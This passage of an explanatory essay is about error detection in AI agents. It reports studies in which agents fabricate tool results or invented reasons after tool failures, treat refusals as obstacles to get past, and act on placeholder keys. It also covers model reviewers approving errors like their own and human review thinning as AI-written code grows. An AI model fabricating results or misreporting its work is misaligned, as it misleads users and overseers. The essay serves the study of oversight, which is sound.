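A task contract sets out the goal, the limits and the criteria for accepting the result. The harness can then test the agent's work against something closer to the user's intention. That would explain why contracts were estimated to address more of these errors, most of which were wrong decisions or fabrications. But a language model made the estimates by reading the traces, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. A contract that looks sufficient in hindsight may also be hard to write in advance.

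### When a tool reports an error

In Kraishan's experiment with faulty tools, agents flagged explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which gives these results for six models and 1,920 trials, also reports how often agents complained when nothing was wrong. They did so in 26.8 per cent of cases. If agents raise false alarms just as often when there is a fault, we can correct the share of faults they flagged to estimate how many they really recognised:

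explicit errors: (91.3 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 88 per cent

plausible wrong values: (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44 per cent

By this estimate, agents recognise explicit errors twice as often as plausible wrong values. Prompting them to check the result after every call did not close the gap. Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than the corresponding ordinary models and changed their plans more often, but recovered no better.

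An agent that notices a block may also be unable to get past it. Two runs without faults agreed only 63.3 per cent of the time, and only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery below that baseline, to 39.9 per cent. A missing tool is hard to overlook, but the agent may have no other way to do the job.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines what agents report after a tool has failed. In 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt, they gave a value the tool had not returned or invented a reason for withholding one. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure. When it was, agents reported the failure honestly. The study audited nine prompts from production frameworks, and none specified what to do in this situation. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten.

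Refusals seem to have a similar effect to error messages. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents in a more realistic environment than simulated files and canned error messages, and found that 6 to 26 per cent of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. Faults that returned partial data led to fabrication in up to 38 per cent of cases, while outright denials mostly led agents to admit that they had failed. The fabrications began as soon as an agent received the faulty data and accepted it, before it had retried anything or strayed from its goal. But an agent may miss its error even after a clear refusal, because it can treat the refusal as an obstacle to get past instead of a sign that its plan is wrong.

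### Tools that accept a wrong call

Format checks catch malformed calls only if somebody has built the checks in. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four queries to a commercial data service, changing only how they wrote two filters.

| Seniority | Number of employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | no filter | 160,884 |

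The service expects a comma in the range, so "51,200" means from 51 to 200. When Ye and Dang used a hyphen, the service returned as many results as with no filter, which suggests that it had ignored the range. The service did not recognise "vice_president", so it found nobody. All four responses had the standard web code for success, and none contained an error message.

This is worse than what Lewis and Norman call doing nothing, because the service answers a different question from the one the agent asked. The agent can't tell from the response whether companies of that size have no vice-presidents or it used the wrong word. Ye and Dang conclude that the model has done nothing wrong in such a case, which is a little generous if the agent could have looked up the right format in the documentation.

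Sometimes the response does contain a sign of failure, but in its text rather than its status code. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) describes services that return a success code with a message such as "Service under maintenance", which agents often mistake for the answer. The toolkit adds a step after each tool call in which a language model looks for such errors.

An incomplete response can also become more misleading as it passes from tool to agent. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, calls this "silent amplification". Suppose a database returns only the first 100 of 900 matching studies. That is a minor limitation, but it becomes a false finding if the agent writes that only 100 exist.

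### Making a silent failure visible

A harness can expose some silent failures by making extra queries whose results must be consistent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the rule that the number of records meeting a condition plus the number not meeting it must equal the total. If Ye and Dang's service ignored the range in both queries, it would return 160,884 results both inside and outside the range, adding up to twice the total. The rule would not expose the unrecognised "vice_president", because zero people with that label plus everyone without it still equals the total.

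The harness in this study only warns the agent, because a rule the harness has learned may be wrong. After a warning, 70.1 per cent of answers were still wrong, since agents tended to give a number anyway. When a short prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the share of wrong answers fell to 18.2 per cent, though it ranged from 0 to 59 per cent depending on the model. The same prompt had no effect without evidence of a fault.

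Blocking the agent did not make up for missing evidence either. With a judge that lacked such evidence, 71.7 per cent of answers were wrong when the judge only gave advice, and 70.8 per cent were wrong when the harness enforced the judge's verdict by blocking. An agent seems to need both evidence that something is wrong and an acceptable way to stop. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, one extra sentence was enough, probably because the agents could see that the tools had returned no value.

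This protection leaves many tasks unanswered. With faults in a quarter of cases, the guarded agents answered 67 per cent of tasks and got 3.3 per cent of those answers wrong. Out of 100 tasks, that is about 65 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 33 without an answer. Unguarded agents had an error rate of 24.6 per cent, so if they answered everything, they got about 75 right and 25 wrong. In that case, the guard prevents about 23 wrong answers but also loses about 10 right ones. It doesn't find the correct number for the unanswered tasks, so somebody still has to deal with them.

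### A placeholder that the tool accepts

In some of Wang and colleagues' traces, a tool returned a success message after an agent passed it a placeholder, such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` or the file path `path_to_local_copy`.

A format check that required only text would have accepted the placeholder key. The real map service should have rejected it, so the tool may never have contacted the service. The tool reported success, as the agent expected, so the agent had no reason to be surprised. The context then contained a record of a successful call, which would make the error look correct if the agent later reviewed its work.

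People run into the same problem. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes a man who wanted to copy several files into a directory called "public" but had forgotten to create it. The system wrote each file to a single file named "public", overwriting the one before. Brennan adds that users soon learn to list a directory's contents after copying, to see whether the command did what they wanted. An agent could similarly test the map tool by asking it for a distance the agent already knows.

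Engineers could also make the tool reject obvious placeholders, such as any key that begins with "YOUR_", but an invented key of the right length would still pass. A stronger rule would accept a value only if the agent could show where it came from, such as the user's request, a file or an earlier observation. Wang and colleagues judged control over the sources of stored facts to be the most direct remedy in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other control, and most of those runs involved fabrications. Requiring a source would stop an invented key, and also a placeholder unless the agent had copied it from a manual. But it would not stop the order if the agent took the 40 kilograms from an old invoice, because the number would have a source.

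## Being corrected by someone else

Other people can catch an error when they have an advantage that the person who made it lacks. An office manager who asked for 4 kilograms of coffee and saw an order for 40 would know at once that it was wrong. A specialist may know the subject better, and a newcomer may have no earlier guess to defend.

### Fixation

Suppose the coffee in an office tastes weak, and the person who makes it decides the beans are stale. They open a new bag, but the coffee is still weak, so they conclude the whole delivery was stale. They use more beans, which helps a little, as it would if the beans were stale. Then a colleague who hasn't been involved tastes the coffee and asks whether anyone has changed the grinder setting.

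Psychologists call this *fixation*, which Woods and colleagues define as sticking to an inappropriate judgement or course of action despite opportunities to revise it. The first judgement is usually reasonable given the evidence at the time, but as the situation develops, the person misses, discounts or explains away new evidence. The crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl seem to have done this.

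Fixation differs from ignorance in that the person has the relevant knowledge, but their current beliefs affect whether it comes to mind. The person making coffee knows what a grinder does and will probably find the explanation obvious once the colleague mentions it. Woods and colleagues report the same of fixated teams.

Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three patterns of fixated behaviour:

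- In "everything but that", the person jumps from one explanation to another and never considers the right one.
- In "this and nothing else", they repeat the same action or recheck the same data, often aware that it isn't working.
- In "everything is O.K.", they do not react to signs of trouble at all.

Agents can behave in similar ways. The agents whose new plans led them back into much the same loop fit the second pattern, and the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" and waited 81 turns for a reply fits the third. The cause may differ from the human one, because whatever the model wrote under a false belief stays in the agent's context and can influence every later step.

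People are more likely to fixate on a plausible wrong answer when early evidence points strongly to it and the later evidence for the right answer is weaker. A newcomer to the problem has an advantage because they can consider all the evidence together and have not yet committed to an answer.

According to Woods and colleagues, it usually takes someone with a fresh point of view to break a fixation. They suggest adding a person with a different background, having some members of a team form their views separately, or appointing someone to criticise the team's assessment. But newcomers can be wrong. Some contrary evidence is a false alarm, and a person who reconsiders everything at each new signal may never form a coherent picture.

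### How often other people notice an error

In 1997, Doireau and colleagues studied how people detect errors that someone else makes while flying an aircraft. Blavier and colleagues summarise the study, giving a detection rate of 30 per cent and describing detection by others as infrequent. Their summary doesn't make clear whether this is 30 per cent of all errors or only of those detected.

Doireau's group found that outsiders detected an error more easily if they were experts in the domain, if the error was a mistake rather than a slip, and if they had the chance to detect it as it happened. Those who detected an error were also convinced they were right, especially the experts. That conviction could help someone challenge a fixated colleague, but it doesn't guarantee that the challenge is correct.

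The finding about mistakes reverses the usual pattern for people's own errors. An expert can compare a pilot's plan with what they know about flying, even if the pilot believes in the plan. To recognise a slip, though, the expert often needs to know what the pilot meant to do. People working alone know what they meant to do but may not know enough to question it, so catching one's own errors and being corrected by someone else complement each other.

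Alexander recorded who detected the errors in her reports from commercial flight crews. The counts for each type of error come from a slightly different set of cases, so they do not add up exactly to the totals.

| Who detected the error | All errors | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 54 (24%) | 6 (14%) | 22 (26%) | 17 (19%) |
| Another crew member | 42 (19%) | 11 (26%) | 14 (16%) | 20 (22%) |
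| An air traffic controller | 118 (53%) | 26 (60%) | 44 (52%) | 50 (56%) |
| Other ground staff | 10 (4%) | 0 | 5 (6%) | 3 (3%) |

About three quarters of the errors in these reports were detected by someone other than the pilot who made them. But as Alexander points out, pilots tend to file these reports to gain immunity for a violation that a controller has already seen. The table therefore greatly overstates controllers' share of all detected errors. It also does not show that other people are better at catching mistakes, because the differences between slips, lapses and mistakes were not statistically significant.

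The difference between knowledge-based and rule-based mistakes was clearer. Of 24 knowledge-based mistakes, pilots caught 12 themselves and controllers caught 6. Of 29 rule-based mistakes, pilots caught only 3 and controllers caught 17. Alexander suggests that people applying a familiar rule feel sure of it and don't look for contrary evidence, whereas people working out something new are less certain and check more. The numbers are small, but an outsider may be most useful when someone is confidently following a routine that doesn't fit.

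A second person also needs to see what the first is doing. Alexander found that crew members caught 26 of each other's errors in 121 reports from highly automated aircraft, and 7 in 124 reports from conventional ones. She had expected them to catch fewer on automated aircraft, because it is harder to see what a colleague enters into the computer. She suggests they caught more because automated cockpits display the target altitude in more places. Another possible explanation is that crew members there notice errors later, so more of those errors end up in reports.

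Alexander warned that air traffic controllers could catch fewer errors if pilots were allowed to change their flight paths without permission, since controllers would no longer know what a pilot intended. People who review AI agents' work could have the same problem. If an agent can choose how to reach a goal, a reviewer who knows only the goal has less to compare each step with.

### Three kinds of reviewer for an agent

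For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of a newcomer is a copy of the same model with a fresh context. The copy has the same general knowledge as the first agent, so in that respect its review is still unaided. But its context doesn't include the 81 turns in which the first agent wrote that a reply was on its way. The harness can also give the copy facts that the first agent no longer has, such as an instruction lost in compaction.

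*Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives another reason to review work in a separate session. The model then receives the work as outside input, which might remove the blind spot Tsui found for errors in a model's own reply. *Cross-Context Review* presents this as a hypothesis and does not measure the blind spot directly.

The benefit may be small for errors that models made themselves, since models seldom caught these even when Tsui presented them as the user's. But those errors came from written answers. A fresh context could help more after a long agent run, because it also removes the history that made a false belief look reasonable.

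How well a reviewer can catch an agent's errors depends on what the harness passes on. A reviewer that receives the complete trace also receives every argument for the false belief. If it receives only the final result, it may lack evidence of the error. For example, a reviewer that sees only a finished software build cannot detect that the agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to make room for it. One solution is to have the reviewer assess the instruction and the current state of the files before reading the agent's account, in line with the advice that team members form their views separately.

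A different model may have different habits and may have learned facts that the first one did not, such as that the supplier's catalogue lists prices per half kilogram. It therefore has a better chance than a copy of recognising a mistake. But it has no more information than the first agent about what the user wants, unless the harness provides it. A copy can recover the first model's predictions by rereading the text, which a different model cannot do, so a copy may be better at recognising an unlucky draw.

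A human reviewer can have information that no one has written down. The office manager knows how much coffee people drink, that the storeroom is small and that last month's large order was for a conference. They can also check a cupboard or phone the supplier. A reviewer who didn't give the original instruction has less of this advantage, and may know the project less well than an agent that has just read all its files. People also read more slowly than agents produce work.

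### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers examine the same work and each misses 30 per cent of the errors. If their misses are independent, the second misses 30 per cent of whatever got past the first, so both miss

0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent

Their misses will often be correlated, because some errors are hard for both to see. Let *m* be the share of errors that each checker misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is then

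P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the result for independent checkers. The second is their covariance, which measures how much more often they miss the same error than independent checkers would. With *m* at 0.3 and *ρ* at 0.5, the result is

0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5 per cent

More than twice as many errors now get past both checkers. The second checker misses 65 per cent of the errors that the first one missed (0.195 / 0.3) and catches only 35 per cent.

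A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice. If the checkers miss different shares of errors, *m₁* and *m₂*, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

| Second checker | Errors it misses alone | Correlation with the first checker | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent | 30% | 0 | 9% |
| Less accurate, independent | 50% | 0 | 15% |
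| Equally good, correlated | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |
| Always misses the same errors | 30% | 1 | 30% |

Adding more checkers may not solve the problem. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because all the checkers miss the same 17.6 per cent or so of errors and each independently misses 15 per cent of the rest. Each would then miss 30 per cent overall, and any two would both miss 19.5 per cent. A third checker of the same kind would reduce this only to 17.9 per cent, and adding more could not reduce it below about 17.6. If the checkers were fully independent, two would both miss 9 per cent, and a third would reduce this to 2.7.

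The same reasoning applies to an agent and its reviewer. The agent has usually had some chance to catch its own errors, so the reviewer sees the ones the agent missed. A reviewer that catches 70 per cent of errors in a general test may catch a much smaller share of these.

### Wrong answers that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar different models' errors are. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

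On the first leaderboard, Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On the second, run by Hugging Face, the models agreed 42.3 per cent of the time. Random choices would have matched only 12.7 per cent of the time there, because most questions had more options.

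Models from the same company agreed more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models with the same underlying design also agreed more often. But models from different companies could still make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, design and size. On Helm, agreement was about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, compared with 2 points higher when both models came from the same company. If this trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a second model will be less useful for catching those that remain.

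The 60 per cent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It cannot replace *ρ* in the formula, because *ρ* depends on how often they miss the same errors. Random choice is also a low standard for comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people who had studied separately would probably also agree more than a third of the time when both were wrong. If the answer key contains errors, accurate models may agree on an answer that is right but marked wrong.

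A third test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring how strongly models' errors correlate. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared each rating with a human one. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. But judgements of résumés are subjective, and if the human rater was unusually harsh on one candidate, all the models would appear to err in the same direction.

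Shared wrong answers matter for review because a reviewer is likely to approve an answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues showed this by using models as judges that marked another model's answer correct if it matched their own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, and in some cases the overestimate was larger for models from the judge's own company. Each judge also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

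This extends the evidence from Jin's and Lu's groups that models are lenient with their own wrong answers and with similar ones. Using a reviewer model from another company should reduce this leniency but won't remove it if both models have learned the same misconception.

Comparing an answer with one's own is a crude way to review it. A reviewer that reads the steps behind an answer can find an error it would have made itself, just as people can spot a flaw in an argument they might have used.

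### Model reviewers in practice

Reviews of scientific papers give some evidence of how much AI reviewers' criticisms overlap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 expert scientists assess reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. It counted how often both reviewers in a pair made the same criticism of the same part of a paper.

| Pair of reviewers | Same criticism of the same part |
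|---|---|
| Two people | 3.4% |
| A person and an AI reviewer | 5.1% |
| Two AI reviewers | 20.9% |

AI reviewers repeated each other's criticisms about six times as often as people did. Replacing one person on a panel with an AI reviewer would therefore hardly reduce the variety of criticisms, but replacing everyone with AI reviewers would reduce it. A panel of three AI reviewers commented on 83.0 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3 per cent of that panel's specific criticisms.

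Human reviewers of the same paper overlap little in the points they make, so each probably misses much of what the others find. A panel of people may still be better than a panel of AI reviewers because its members miss different things, even if a single AI reviewer finds as much as a single person.

AI reviewers also found real problems that people had missed. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers made, 81.8 per cent were correct. Somebody has to identify the incorrect ones, because an agent that accepted every criticism would sometimes change work that was right.

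*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of authors and reviewers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference that added AI reviews to its human ones. Of the respondents, 49.4 per cent agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0 per cent disagreed. Among authors, 34.4 per cent thought the AI review had raised important points missing from the human reviews, and 37.6 per cent disagreed.

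These are opinions rather than counts of errors, and authors have an interest in which criticisms count as important. Still, the survey shows that a useful review may have little effect. Of the respondents, 53.9 per cent judged the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8 per cent said that one had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper. For some, the AI review may have confirmed what they already thought. But criticism leads to a correction only if someone acts on it, and in some of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, agents expressed doubts that no one acted on.

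### When people cannot read everything

Software companies now use both models and people to review agents' work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* completed per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the shared code.

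By the end of the period, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

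There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number of commented reviews rose by about two thirds even though their share fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without writing anything. This increase suggests that people kept up partly by reading less closely, though a reviewer may read carefully and still approve without comment. He and his colleagues cite warnings from research on automation that people come to rely too heavily on systems they can't keep up with.

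The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but warn that such measures miss some defects and maintenance problems.

The AI reviews may have caught about as many errors as the human reviews they replaced, or the human reviews may have caught few serious errors. Errors may also have got through that nobody has noticed yet. The record, like Sellen's diaries, contains only errors that somebody found. When fewer people read the code, errors are more likely to stay hidden until they cause a visible failure.

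If the same AI model, or a closely related one, both writes and reviews the code, 84 per cent coverage may protect the company less than it appears to. A person could help measure this by reading a small sample of the changes that an AI reviewer approved and counting the errors that both the writer and the reviewer missed.

When people did look at AI-written changes, they seem to have engaged with them. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those attributed to AI received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to completion. The number of review rounds did not rise, so extra rewriting probably did not cause the delay. All these figures come from one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, and AI-written changes may have differed from the others in ways the researchers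 could not measure.

People also correct agents during the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. In the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours. The need for intervention rose with task complexity.

A researcher may intervene to answer a question, grant access to a system or change their mind about what they want, so an intervention is not necessarily the correction of an error. An AI classifier rated the tasks, and OpenAI excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. The figure also does not measure how many of the tasks would have failed without help, so it is better evidence that people still steer long tasks than of how many errors they catch.

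People can only do so much steering. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if the researchers had done nothing but supervise agents, they could have spent only about two hours and 35 minutes on each eight-hour day of agent work.
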